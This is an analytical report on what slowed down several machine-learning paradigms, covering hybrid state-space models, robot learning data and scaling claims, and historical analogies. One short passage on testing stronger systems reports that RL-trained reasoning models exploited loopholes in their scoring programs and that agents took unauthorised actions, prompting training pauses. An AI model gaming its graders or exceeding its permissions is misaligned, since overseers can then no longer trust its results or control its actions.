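vLLM had already supported Kimi Linear on its release in October 2025, so a programmer could download a hybrid and run it with standard tools. By that measure, hybrids reached routine use four years after S4. Pure state-space models have still not beaten transformers at the top of general language modelling.

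### How much was the hardware lottery?

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that an idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if it is no better than the alternatives. Her recent example of an idea that lost out is capsule networks, an image-recognition design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, which work best on large matrix multiplications. A new chip takes two to three years and costs $30 million to $80 million to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that already have a market. Hooker concedes that the theory is hard to test because nobody can rerun history with different chips.

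State-space models offer a partial test of whether poor hardware fit held back alternatives to attention, since researchers later rewrote them to suit the chips. Mamba-2 (2024) turned most of the recurrence into matrix multiplications. Leiphone's *Kimi K3 发布 47 页技术报告，最有价值的创新点是这些* explains that Moonshot limited how fast the state can fade in K3, which let all of this work run on the GPU's matrix units. Such changes made the models faster, but they still needed attention for exact recall, which suggests that hardware fit was not the whole problem. In Nvidia's test, four attention layers fixed most of that weakness on the same chips.

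Weak recall is a better explanation than hardware and software limits for why pure linear models did not displace the transformer, though those limits explain much of the delay and cost. The two causes overlap because a larger state stores more information, and Mamba used a small one partly so that it would fit in fast memory. Mamba-2's matrix form made it practical to use states eight times as large. Chips built for recurrence might have allowed larger states sooner, but any fixed-size state eventually fills up.

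Software also ties a method to particular chips. In *The Grand Illusion* (2023), Fraser Mince, Hooker and colleagues ran functions from three popular frameworks on GPUs and TPUs. A framework could lose more than 40% of its key functions when moved to the other kind of chip, and many of those that still worked became much slower. Those figures are from 2023, but the problem persists. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX* found Nvidia's chips over 20 times ahead of AMD's on Qwen3.5 at one response speed, with the same serving program on both. The comparison does not isolate the linear layers, so missing kernels for other parts of the model could be responsible for the gap.

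A new kind of model can avoid some of these costs by starting from a trained transformer, as some text diffusion models do. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) converts a trained transformer into a hybrid by replacing some of its attention layers. Choosing which ones to keep is difficult because there are too many combinations to try, about 70 billion for a 48-layer model that keeps 12.

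Attention has also become more efficient. Sparse attention still stores every token's keys and values but reads only a selection of them for each new token, which reduces computation without compressing the text into a fixed state. Z.ai's GLM-5 uses a version from DeepSeek. MiniMax chose its own version for M3 in 2026, as VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports, instead of returning to lightning attention.

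## Robot learning with large pretrained models, 2022 to 2026

Language models learned from text that people had written for other purposes. No comparable record exists of the commands a robot's motors should receive when its cameras show, for example, a cup on a table. Each hour of this data takes someone an hour of moving a robot or a similar device, and faster chips do not reduce that time. Since 2022, laboratories have greatly increased the supply, mainly by finding ways to collect data without a robot.

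### From pictures and words to movements

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the apple in the bowl", and outputs motor commands. It repeats this several times a second, so it can adjust each command to the result of the last one. Google DeepMind's *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) gave such models their name. The team took models that could already answer questions about pictures and trained them to write movements as text. Each command is a string of eight whole numbers: one for whether to end the task, three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its rotation and one for how far it opens.

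The program converts each movement to a whole number by dividing its range into 256 bins. If the gripper can move up to 10 cm either way along one axis, each bin covers 20 / 256, or about 0.0781 cm. A move of 3 cm to the right ends 13 cm from the left end of the range, and 13 / 0.0781 is about 166. The model learns to output "166" through the same training that taught it to predict words.

Pretraining on text and images helped robots most with unfamiliar objects, settings and commands. RT-2 did about as well as RT-1, a much smaller predecessor trained on the same robot data, on instructions that were in its training data. It succeeded about twice as often as RT-1 with new objects, backgrounds and rooms. The best version succeeded more than three times as often on commands that required knowledge missing from the robot data, such as pushing a can onto a picture of a heart. But Brohan and colleagues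 found that pretraining added no new movements. It provided the prior knowledge that Yao thought earlier agents lacked, but only about objects and words.

Large models were also slow. The biggest RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, ran in a data centre and sent the robot only one to three commands a second. In October 2024 the start-up Physical Intelligence released π0, which adds a small network that generates up to a second of smooth motion at once, using a method closely related to diffusion. This let it send 50 commands a second. Better design relieved much of the speed problem, but demonstrations were still scarce.

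### How long collection takes

The robot data for both Google models came from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot while a program records the images and commands. *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that operators used 13 robots to collect about 130,000 demonstrations over 17 months. The resulting model carried out more than 700 instructions it had been trained on, with a 97% success rate.

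The time needed for a larger collection is

days = hours of data wanted / (robots × useful hours per robot per day)

For 100,000 hours, with robots working every day of the year, this gives:

| Robots | Useful hours per robot per day | Hours collected per day | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.25 | 3.25 | 84 years |
| 13 | 6 | 78 | 3.5 years |
| 100 | 6 | 600 | 167 days |
| 1,000 | 6 | 6,000 | 17 days |

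The quarter of an hour in the first row is close to what the RT-1 figures imply. Assuming each demonstration lasted 30 seconds, the whole collection came to about 1,080 hours. Thirteen robots working for roughly 360 days make 4,680 robot-days, so each robot produced about 14 minutes of data per day. Much of the remaining time presumably went on tests, repairs and putting objects back where they started.

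Although robot data must be recorded in real time, a company can collect it faster by buying more robots. The cost per hour is harder to reduce. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, operators' time costs at least $3 million for 100,000 recorded hours and $30 million for a million hours, regardless of chip speed.

Nobody knows how much robot data would be enough. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. The largest robot dataset with a published size contains half a million hours, or about 57 years. The comparison is rough, because an hour of reading is not equivalent to an hour of folding shirts.

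### Sharing data between robot bodies

Laboratories could share data instead of each collecting more if one robot's experience helped another. O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) combined 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories in *Open X-Embodiment*, with over a million recorded attempts by 22 kinds of robot. They retrained RT-1 and RT-2 on part of this collection. In laboratories with little data of their own, the retrained RT-1 succeeded about 50% more often on average than the method each laboratory had been using. The retrained RT-2 was about three times as successful as the original at skills that appeared only in another robot's data.

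The pooling was crude because all the robots shared a seven-number command for the gripper, but the numbers were positions in some datasets and speeds in others. The same command could therefore move two robots quite differently. Even with matching commands, a gripper with a different number of fingers may need to grasp a cup in another way.

More recent models transfer skills better. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that folded laundry on a robot for which the company had no folding data. It folded shirts successfully 80% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, but failed at an air fryer task unless a person coached it. Physical Intelligence sees early signs that the model recombines skills to solve new problems. Similar examples in the training data could also explain the results,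 and the dataset is so large that this is hard to rule out.

Even when a skill transfers to a new robot, engineers still have work to do. In *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) sorted 21 systems and groups of methods by the main task that remained on each new robot. For most, that task was either matching the model's commands to the robot's controls or getting stable contact with objects. None had progressed far enough for safe stopping and recovery to be the main remaining task, and they conclude that researchers have neglected both.

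### Ways round the limit

People can record training data for robots by doing a task with a handheld gripper while a camera and sensors capture their movements in a form that a robot can use. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports more than 100,000 hours of these recordings from homes, shops, offices and factories. A language model wrote descriptions of all the clips in about two weeks, replacing human labour that would have taken far too long. The team still needed over 7,200 hours of data from its own robots to adapt its robot model to them.

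**Human video.** Ordinary video is far more plentiful than robot data, but it contains no motor commands, and human hands move differently from robot grippers. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that adding video of people nearly doubled its model's performance in situations that only the videos covered. The gain appeared only after pretraining on sufficiently varied robot data, so the videos did not remove the need for that data.

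Simulation is the only source of robot training data that gets cheaper as chips improve. A simulator never matches reality exactly, so researchers vary the friction, object weights and lighting from run to run, in the hope that real conditions will fall within the range covered in training. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robotic hand to turn a Rubik's cube with the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The real hand completed 60% of moderately scrambled cubes and 20% of the hardest ones.

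Simulation works well for walking. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained a single control program on about 1,000 simulated bodies with two, four or six legs, and it ran on real robots without further training. Simulation can also extend what a robot arm recognises. In Brohan and colleagues' tests, adding simulated data raised RT-1's success rate from 23% to 87% on objects that had appeared only in simulation. Cloth, paper and liquids are much harder to simulate accurately.

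Robots that do paid work can collect data at little extra cost. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) describes a laundry robot that worked without help 92% of the time, which would be all but about 38 minutes of an eight-hour day. In a warehouse, the same model packed 165 items an hour. The Indian Express' *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines* reports that Skild AI is putting its model on Foxconn's assembly lines in Houston, and that its chief executive, Deepak Pathak, told Reuters that partnerships with robot makers would start a "data flywheel".

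Neither report measures how much the data from these jobs improved the model. The best evidence that practice helps comes from π*0.6, which Physical Intelligence trained with reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts and on human corrections. The company says this more than doubled the work done per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failures.

### Scaling claims

In November 2025 the start-up Generalist AI claimed to have found a scaling law for robot data, similar to those for language models. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* gives it as

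L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

L is the error in predicting the next movement after the model has been adapted to a task, D is the amount of pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants fitted for that task. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept getting better. The company also tested the models on real robots, with evaluators who did not know which model they were judging, and those with more pretraining data succeeded more often.

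Judging by Generalist AI's own figures, data still seemed to be a bottleneck for robotics, although the company concluded that the field is "no longer limited by data". The company had 270,000 hours of data and was adding 10,000 a week. Its training system could process about 60,000 hours a day, so it could get through six weeks of new data in one day and the whole collection in four and a half. Repeated passes and experiments take more compute, but new data still arrived much more slowly than the system could process it.

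As with earlier scaling laws, each equal gain requires doubling the data again, so at a constant collection rate each gain takes twice as long as the last. At 10,000 hours a week, going from 250,000 hours to 500,000 takes 25 weeks, and the next doubling takes 50. Generalist had passed 500,000 hours by April 2026, about what that rate would give.

The dataset is private, so outsiders cannot refit the curve. Two other teams have found the same general trend with their own data. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that success kept rising between 3,000 and 20,000 hours of data from nine kinds of robot, and calls this the first evidence of its kind, a claim Generalist had already made for itself. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* gives more detail. Its team tested robots on four household tasks in rooms they had not seen before:

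| Hours of handheld data in pretraining | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26% |
| 2,500 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 20,000 | 75% |

The last doubling of the data added 6 percentage points, while doubling the model from 5 billion to 10 billion parameters added 4, so the team concluded that data was the main bottleneck. But it ran these comparisons on 20,000 hours of data, a fifth of what it had, because it lacked the compute for more. Once handheld devices had made data cheaper, compute limited the experiments. Some teams are also trying much larger models. *ScaleVLA* (2026) scales this kind of model to 552 billion parameters, ten times as many as the largest RT-2.

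These studies suggest that more data helps, at least up to tens of thousands of hours. They do not confirm Generalist's formula, because a success rate cannot exceed 100% and prediction error is only loosely related to whether a robot completes a task such as folding a shirt.

### Reliability and the cost of testing

Small failure rates compound over long tasks. RT-1 succeeded on 97% of the instructions it had practised. If each step of a task succeeds at that rate and the robot cannot notice a mistake and try again, a 20-step task succeeds 54% of the time (0.97²⁰) and a 50-step task 22%. Raising the rate to 99% per step brings the 50-step task to 61%.

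Generalist AI claims that its GEN-1 model, released in April 2026, has a 99% success rate on whole tasks after about one hour of robot data for each, compared with 64% for GEN-0. It also folds a box in 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for earlier models. The 64% matches the average of the three tasks the company reports in detail (servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones), so the comparison is probably based on those three. Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 did not reach 99% on other tasks the company tried.

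If a robot succeeds n times in a row, its true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. GEN-1 packed blocks 1,800 times in a row, so its failure rate on that task is probably below 0.2%. Its runs of 100 phones and 86 T-shirts support only weaker limits of 3% and 3.5%. All these limits assume that the company did not pick its best runs.

Testing is slow for the same reason that collecting data is. A team needs about 430 attempts with each robot to distinguish a 95% success rate from a 90% one. At three minutes per attempt, including putting everything back, that comparison takes 43 hours of robot time. Many published comparisons are far smaller. In one, after training on less than ten hours of data per task, Xiaomi's model succeeded in 75% of attempts at four new tasks and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded in 40%, but each model made only ten attempts per task.

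Simulated tests are cheaper than tests on real robots, and they show that the models still fail at many tasks. On RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, Xiaomi's model completed 80% of the simple tasks but only 32% of the multi-step tasks it had not been trained on. On RoboDojo, a harder test, it followed open-ended instructions successfully less than 4% of the time. Both results were the best among the models compared.

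### How mature the method is

The proposal and the working demonstration came with the two Google models in 2022 and 2023. Whether there has been a breakthrough depends on which existing method the learned models are compared with. In factories, that method is the conventionally programmed robot, which repeats one movement quickly and precisely. Generalist compared GEN-1 with other learned models, and a purpose-built machine might well fold identical boxes faster. The case for a breakthrough is stronger for crumpled laundry, which conventional automation handles poorly, but it relies mostly on companies' own results.

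Robot learning has not reached routine use. Physical Intelligence published the weights of π0 and the code for adapting it in February 2025, but a year later the company wrote that robotics still lacked the ready-made models that software developers take for granted (Physical Intelligence, 2026). On 13 October 2026 it opened a test version of a service that lets customers upload data, adapt the company's models and run the adapted models on their own robots. The service has a waiting list, and customers still have to collect the data and make the robot safe.

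Researchers disagree about what would speed this up. Generalist and Xiaomi expect further gains from larger collections. Goldberg, as summarised by Domae and colleagues, thinks useful data will accumulate only once robots work reliably enough for people to keep using them, and that this reliability requires conventional engineering as well as learning. The handheld collections weaken his argument, because they grew to hundreds of thousands of hours without any working robots. But they cannot record how a particular robot fails, which is the data a robot most needs to recover from its own mistakes.

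## What the seven cases have in common and why their bottlenecks differ

In six of the seven cases, the bottleneck moved at least twice. Robot learning is the exception so far, because recorded movements have been scarce for most of its short history. Each cell in the table gives the year of a milestone, followed by what was scarcest in the period after it. A dash means the same work also reached the next milestone.

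| Case | Proposal | Working demonstration | Breakthrough | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 1980: a training method, compute | 1989: compute, labelled photographs | 2012: designs for deep networks, tools | About 2016: expert labels |
| Deep RL in games (unfinished) | Early 1990s: stable training | 2013: simulated experience | 2016: knowledge of the world | Not reached |
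| Transformer language models | 2017: – | 2017: – | 2017: willingness to spend, careful experiments, human feedback | 2022: text, experts' time, power, memory chips |
| Diffusion models for images | 2015: – | 2015: a better objective and network | 2021: compute per image | 2022: accurate captions |
| RL for reasoning | 2022: – | 2022: capable base models | 2024: a public recipe, suitable problems | 2025: environments, safe training |
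| State-space and linear-attention models (unfinished in pure form) | 2020: stable long memory | 2021: fast kernels, exact recall | 2024, hybrids only: tests of long-range reasoning | 2025, hybrids only: serving software |
| Robot learning (unfinished) | 2022: recorded movements | 2023: recorded movements, reliability | Disputed | Not reached |

Some of these dates are debatable. For example, Tesauro's backgammon program is treated here as the proposal of deep RL, but it could also count as the working demonstration. Deep RL remains unfinished because a user still needs a fast, exact simulator and a reliable score, and few tasks outside games offer both. Which input was scarce at each stage is also a judgement. Nobody measured the elasticities at the time, so the main evidence is which improvement came just before progress resumed, and this evidence is ambiguous when several inputs improved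 together, as they often did.

Even so, the cases follow a rough pattern. Convolutional networks, deep RL, diffusion and state-space models at first mostly lacked a technique that made training work, and more chips alone would not have supplied it. Later, developers often ran short of things that take skilled people's time, such as expert labels and realistic practice tasks. Compute was a main shortage at some stage for convolutional networks, game-playing agents and diffusion models, but it was not the main shortage throughout in any of these cases.

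### Where the clock starts

Five of the seven cases have reached routine use, if hybrid models count as state-space models. How fast they seem to have matured depends on the date chosen as the start.

| Case | Years from proposal | Years from demonstration | Years from breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 36 | 27 | 4 |
| Diffusion models | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Transformer language models | 5 | 5 | 5 |
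| Linear-attention hybrids | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| RL for reasoning | 3 | 3 | Under 1 |

Transformers matured seven times as fast as convolutional networks when measured from the proposal, but were the slowest of the five when measured from the breakthrough. A single 2017 paper proposed the transformer and showed that it beat the best translation systems, whereas convolutional networks had their breakthrough 32 years after they were proposed.

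A forecaster who mixes starting points can find a regularity that isn't there. The five years counted from the transformer paper start when the method was proposed, but the four years counted from AlexNet leave out the history of convolutional networks before 2012. The two figures are therefore not good evidence that a new method needs about five years. A forecast for a method invented in 2030 needs the time from proposal, while the time from breakthrough applies to a method that has already beaten its incumbent.

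Even a paradigm's original proposal is easy to identify only in hindsight. Diffusion took seven years to mature counting from the 2015 paper, but two counting from the improved version of 2020, and a historian unaware of the 2015 paper would have reported two years.

### Famous successes and unfinished cases

A list of well-known methods makes success look more likely than it is. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artifacts*, the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker criticise scholars for preferring to study successful innovations and then using that success to explain how the technology developed.

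The same preference distorts forecasts. Suppose researchers propose 20 methods, of which four mature in five years and 16 never do. Someone who studied only the four would conclude that methods take five years to mature, but a new method would have only a one-in-five chance of maturing that soon. All seven cases in the table became prominent enough for people to write their histories. The table omits capsule networks, which ran badly on GPUs.

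Leaving out unfinished cases has a similar effect. The median time from proposal to routine use is five years for the five finished cases. Deep RL has gone more than 30 years without reaching routine use, and robot learning has gone four. With both included, the median stays at five years if robot learning matures by 2027, but rises to seven if it takes until 2029 or later.

The list of failures is not final either. Most researchers would have included convolutional networks in 2005, and many would have included diffusion in 2019. Some methods that look like failures today may only lack an input that is not yet available.

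The seven cases are also not independent. Reasoning models start from trained transformers, hybrids keep some attention layers, and robot models start from networks that can already answer questions about pictures. Their short histories partly reflect the transformer's success, so they are weaker evidence about a method that would have to start from nothing.

### One shortage behind another

Five mechanisms could explain why bottlenecks move, and each fits some cases better than others. The simplest is that relieving one shortage exposes the next, as the minimum rule predicts.

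Economic historians have also observed bottlenecks shifting in manufacturing. *The Direction of Technological Change* (Rosenberg, 1969) argues that imbalances within a technology largely determine which problems inventors work on first. The wish to cut costs cannot explain the order, because firms always have it. In the eighteenth century, Kay's flying shuttle let weavers work faster than spinners could supply yarn. Inventors then improved spinning so much that weaving became the slow step, until Cartwright introduced the power loom.

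His most detailed example is a new steel for cutting tools, which Frederick Taylor and his associates exhibited in Paris in 1900. Their tools made heavy cuts in hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, compared with at most 22 before. Existing lathes could not withstand the strain or run fast enough, so manufacturers redesigned the frames, gears and controls. Some of the new parts, such as gears that an operator could change by shifting a lever, went well beyond what the steel required.

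Rosenberg calls this overshooting, and it helps explain why relieving a shortage seldom leaves the inputs in balance. For example, Li's team collected so many labelled photographs for ImageNet that the best methods of 2010 and 2011 gained little from them, and the field was now short of methods that could use the data.

Robot learning is a more recent case. After handheld grippers made recordings cheaper, Xiaomi's team had only enough compute to run its scaling comparisons on a fifth of its data. GPT-3 fits the pattern less well, because more compute and text also eased the shortage of labelled data. It could do many tasks without the thousands of labelled examples that each had required before.

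Rosenberg thought the signals machinery produces are "compelling and fairly obvious". They were in robotics, where Xiaomi and Generalist AI both saw that recordings were scarce and built huge collections. But Li's colleagues advised her against collecting photographs, and laboratories spent two years training their largest language models on too little text without noticing.

Rosenberg's point about farming may explain part of this. He thought imbalances had directed invention less in farming than in industry, because a farmer could see a problem but usually lacked the training to solve it. Computer vision researchers had the skill to build a large dataset but little reason to, because prestige came from building models. So a visible shortage attracts effort only if the people who see it can fix it and stand to gain. Rosenberg warns that historical examples prove nothing by themselves, and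 this applies equally to these seven cases.

### Different data for different training signals

A method that learns from a new signal often cannot use the data earlier methods relied on. ImageNet's labels name the object in a photograph, but a model that generates images from prompts has to learn from full descriptions. Text gives a language model a next word to predict at every position, but it doesn't contain the motor commands a robot needs to lift a cup. A reasoning model can train only on problems whose answers can be checked reliably, and most of what people have written includes no such check.

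Robot learning supports this explanation best. Its developers had excellent neural networks and fast chips from the start, but still needed 17 months to record the first large set of demonstrations.

State-space models do not fit this pattern at all. They predict the next token from the same text as transformers, so their developers had all the training data they could use. The bottleneck still moved from stable memory to kernels, and then to recall, testing and serving software.

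The bottleneck in each case depended on what was new about the method. A new architecture with an old training signal can use existing data but may need new kernels and serving systems. If only the training signal is new, developers can keep their chips and most of their software but may need new data, as happened with reinforcement learning for reasoning. A forecaster can therefore make a rough guess about the next bottleneck from a description of the method alone.

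The guess is rough. For example, text diffusion changed the training signal but needed no new data, because its developers could hide words in existing text.

### What earlier investment can supply

New methods borrow a lot from old ones. DeepMind built its Atari agent with AlexNet's GPU code, and image diffusion models used networks designed for other tasks. *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* attributes much of the progress of neural networks to specialised chips and to open-source frameworks, which greatly increased the number of people who could use the methods. Both were available to every later paradigm in the table.

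Borrowed equipment usually needs some adaptation. During the bicycle craze of the 1890s, manufacturers shaped the outside of wheel hubs with forming tools, which had previously cut soft metals for products such as the caps of salt and pepper boxes. These tools were so fast that drilling the inside of the hub became the bottleneck, so manufacturers adopted an oil-cooled drill from the gun trade. Rosenberg notes that neither tool was new, but both had to work on new materials or in new settings.

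State-space models needed more adaptation than most. They ran on the same GPUs as transformers, but programmers had to write new kernels and, years later, change how servers save and reuse earlier work. Knowledge about an old paradigm also only partly carries over to a new one, which Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* calls a "paradigm tax". It argues that AI systems that do research will at first rely heavily on the large body of human writing about transformers, while a newly discovered technique will have no textbooks, blog posts or code. The argument is about AI systems, but people new to a technique also learn from textbooks and other people's code.

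Past investment can work against a new method. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) describes the American inventor Elmer Sperry, who rarely found an established manufacturer willing to give up a product it had invested heavily in, so he often had to create a business as well as a device. Text diffusion faces a similar difficulty in competing with next-token models and their mature software.

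Reinforcement learning for reasoning is the main exception. Laboratories could add it to models, chips and serving systems they already had, and it went from breakthrough to routine use in about eight months. It required little that was new, mainly a supply of problems whose answers could be checked, and that supply became a serious constraint only later.

### Faults that appear at scale

A weakness can be harmless in a small system and serious in a large one. Hughes gives the example of the ship's compass. During the nineteenth century, shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and later installed electric motors. The iron and the motors both disturbed the magnetic compass, and guns were gaining range, which magnified the aiming errors this caused. If a faulty compass puts the aim off by one degree, a shell misses by about 35 metres at 2 kilometres and about 175 metres at 10 kilometres.

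Hughes uses the term "reverse salient" for a part of a growing system that lags behind the rest, by analogy with a stretch of a military front that has fallen behind the advance. By the eve of the First World War, several inventors, including Sperry, had introduced a compass based on a gyroscope.

The compass was adequate until other parts of the ship changed, unlike a resource that was scarce from the start. Similarly, when laboratories split RL training between two groups of chips, rounding differences between the groups lowered the maximum performance that training could reach.

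MiniMax's hybrid model is the best evidence that scale itself plays a role, because its weakness at multi-hop reasoning became clear only at a larger size.

The mistaken advice about model size and training text is a counterexample. The error arose because small models behave unusually, and researchers later found it using models of under a billion parameters. Large runs can also go as expected. The first half of Meta's 100,000-hour RL run, for example, closely predicted the second half. The difference may come from what a team measures, since an average score often follows a smooth curve and may change little when a particular skill fails.

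The mistaken advice also exposes a gap in the historical accounts. Shields (2007), in *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems*, proposes four conditions for a reverse salient:

- The system is still expanding.
- People who could fix the problem are able to see it.
- The problem blocks an important goal.
- The cause is specific to the system, unlike a general lack of capital.

The error in model size met every condition except visibility. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) describes how many inventors worked independently on each of the known problems of electrification, such as the design of generators, transformers and light bulbs. A history of the problems that inventors chose to work on will tend to miss the ones nobody noticed.

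### Testing and containing stronger systems

As a system improves, its failures become rarer and take longer to find. By the 3/n rule, showing that a robot fails less than 1% of the time takes 300 attempts without a failure, or 15 hours at three minutes per attempt. Showing that it fails less than 0.1% of the time takes 3,000 such attempts, or 150 hours.

For language models, the remaining errors are also harder to recognise. Dhar's *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* names trust as the main barrier for the current generation of models. Users cannot be sure that a plausible answer is right, and nobody can easily inspect the network's knowledge because it is spread over so many weights.

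Reinforcement learning for reasoning provides the strongest support, because its developers ran into both problems. Better models found more loopholes in the programs that scored them, and agents took unauthorised actions that led to the training pauses of 2026.

The contest between models and checkers resembles Rosenberg's example of guns and armour. In the second half of the nineteenth century, each more powerful naval gun led to thicker plates, and by 1881 one British warship had armour 24 inches thick in places. Body armour, however, failed to keep up with firearms, because a suit that could stop a bullet was too heavy to wear. People work to correct such imbalances but do not always succeed, and nobody knows whether better checkers can keep up with better models.

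A system is hard to test when no program can judge its results, and hard to contain when it can act outside its test. AlphaZero shows that strength alone does not cause these difficulties. It plays far better than any human, yet its developers could test each new version by having it play the previous one. Running it endangers nobody because it can only choose moves on a board.

### Do eras end only when researchers avoid a bottleneck?

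In *Machine Learning Eras and their Bottlenecks*, Tim Pearce makes a bolder claim about how one paradigm replaces another. He argues that an era ends only when researchers avoid its bottleneck, never when they widen it, though many try to. In his account, two such efforts failed to end their eras. In the 2000s most researchers were improving hand-designed features, and in the 2010s many tried to get more out of scarce labels, for example by letting a program choose which examples people should label.

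Dhar divides the history differently and adds an earlier transition that fits the claim. Expert systems, the leading approach from the mid-1960s to the late 1980s, applied rules that engineers got from human specialists. Extracting these rules could take years or even decades, and rules that made sense individually often gave bad results together. Learning algorithms avoided the problem by finding the relationships in data.

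All three transitions came from avoiding a bottleneck, but three is very little evidence. Even if only 37% of transitions came from avoiding a bottleneck in the long run, three in a row would occur about one time in 20. Pearce himself calls it risky to extrapolate from three eras.

The claim is also partly true by definition. Pearce starts a new era when the approach to modelling changes, so his eras could hardly end through a bigger supply of the same input. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), which covers more than 120 models, instead uses the amount of computation used in training to distinguish a period before deep learning, a deep learning era and a large-scale era. Under that division, a larger supply of compute marks a new era.

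Widening a bottleneck clearly works within an era. ImageNet increased the supply of labelled photographs, and AlexNet could not have succeeded without them. Companies are now increasing the supply of practice environments for reasoning models by paying people to build them. Neither example refutes Pearce's rule, which is about how eras end, but a laboratory that treated the rule as advice would have missed both opportunities.

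A method that avoids one shortage also tends to need a large supply of something else. Dhar connects the move from rules to learning with a growing supply of data, and the rise of deep learning with parallel hardware. Next-word prediction removed the need for labels but required far more text and compute. Pearce also observes that each era used more compute than the one before. A more defensible version of his claim is that an era ends when a method replaces a scarce input with one that has become plentiful.

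Pearce predicted that a fourth era would do without a separate stage for fitting a pretrained model to its users' needs. Laboratories have so far instead added a large reinforcement learning stage after pretraining. His prediction that people's contribution would become more indirect has held up better. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason without human-written solutions, and people increasingly write tasks and scoring rules instead of example answers. Because Pearce gave no date for the fourth era, its absence could mean either that he is wrong or that the third era is not over.

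Hughes's account allows for both widening a bottleneck and avoiding it. In a 1987 essay that Shields discusses, Hughes distinguishes conservative inventions, which correct a lagging part and preserve the system, from radical ones, which start a new system. If nobody can correct the lagging part, a competing system may emerge. For example, Edison's direct current could not carry power far at a reasonable cost, and he tried new wiring and storage batteries before alternating current solved the problem.

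By contrast, researchers worked around the poor recall of state-space models by building hybrids that include attention layers from the transformer, the architecture that state-space models were challenging. Pure state-space models still have the limit.

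## Whether more compute, better tools and better data shorten the time to maturity

Suppose a new method takes six years to mature, and its developers spend four of those years waiting for training runs to finish. Chips that are ten times faster would cut the waiting to 0.4 years and the total to 2.4 years. No increase in chip speed could bring the total below two years, because people would still need that time to collect data, write software and work out why the method fails.

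### The ceiling on a speed-up

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about machines with many processors, and engineers call the general form Amdahl's law. If a share p of the time goes to work that becomes s times faster, that work now takes p/s of the old total, and everything else still takes 1 − p:

new time = old time × ((1 − p) + p / s)

In the example, p is 4/6 and s is 10, which gives 6 × (1/3 + 1/15) = 2.4 years. As s grows, p/s approaches zero and the total approaches 6 × 1/3 = 2 years. The table applies the formula to different shares of the same six years.

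| Time spent waiting for training | Total if runs are 2× faster | 10× faster | 100× faster | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 6 years | 5.0 years | 4.2 | 4.02 | 4.0 |
| 4 of 6 years | 4.0 years | 2.4 | 2.04 | 2.0 |
| 5.4 of 6 years | 3.3 years | 1.1 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

In the second row, going from chips that are 10 times faster to chips that are 100 times faster saves only about four months. Halving the two years that don't depend on chip speed would save a full year, so chips are no longer the bottleneck once they are 10 times faster.

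The share p differed a lot between the seven cases. Recording the demonstrations for RT-1 took 17 months, and faster chips would not have shortened that. Diffusion models had few users for five years, although a well-equipped laboratory could probably have trained a good one in a few weeks. Early convolutional networks probably had a high p. The 1989 digit reader took three days to train, so one workstation could complete at most about 120 runs a year.

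Slow training runs also delay the discovery of better techniques. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, recount that Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network in 2022 with modern training techniques and cut its error rate by 60% without changing its size. Researchers in 1989 could in principle have found some of those techniques, but with 120 runs a year they had few chances to try.

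Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, but researchers tend to use faster chips for bigger runs. This is why ImageNet training times rose after AlexNet before they fell. The law also assumes that the parts don't overlap, so a team that collects data while its models train gains less from faster chips than the formula predicts.

### Whether breakthroughs waited for data

In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross suggests that datasets limited many major advances in AI more than algorithms did. For six famous results, he counted how many years earlier the main algorithm was published and how many years earlier the main dataset became available.

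| Result | Year | Age of the algorithm | Age of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of spontaneous speech | 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google translates Arabic and Chinese | 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet nears human accuracy on ImageNet | 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's agent matches people at 29 Atari games | 2015 | 23 | 2 |
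| Average | | 18.2 | 2.7 |

He infers that the algorithms had been published but went unused until a good dataset became available, and that work on datasets might bring breakthroughs about ten times sooner than work on algorithms alone.

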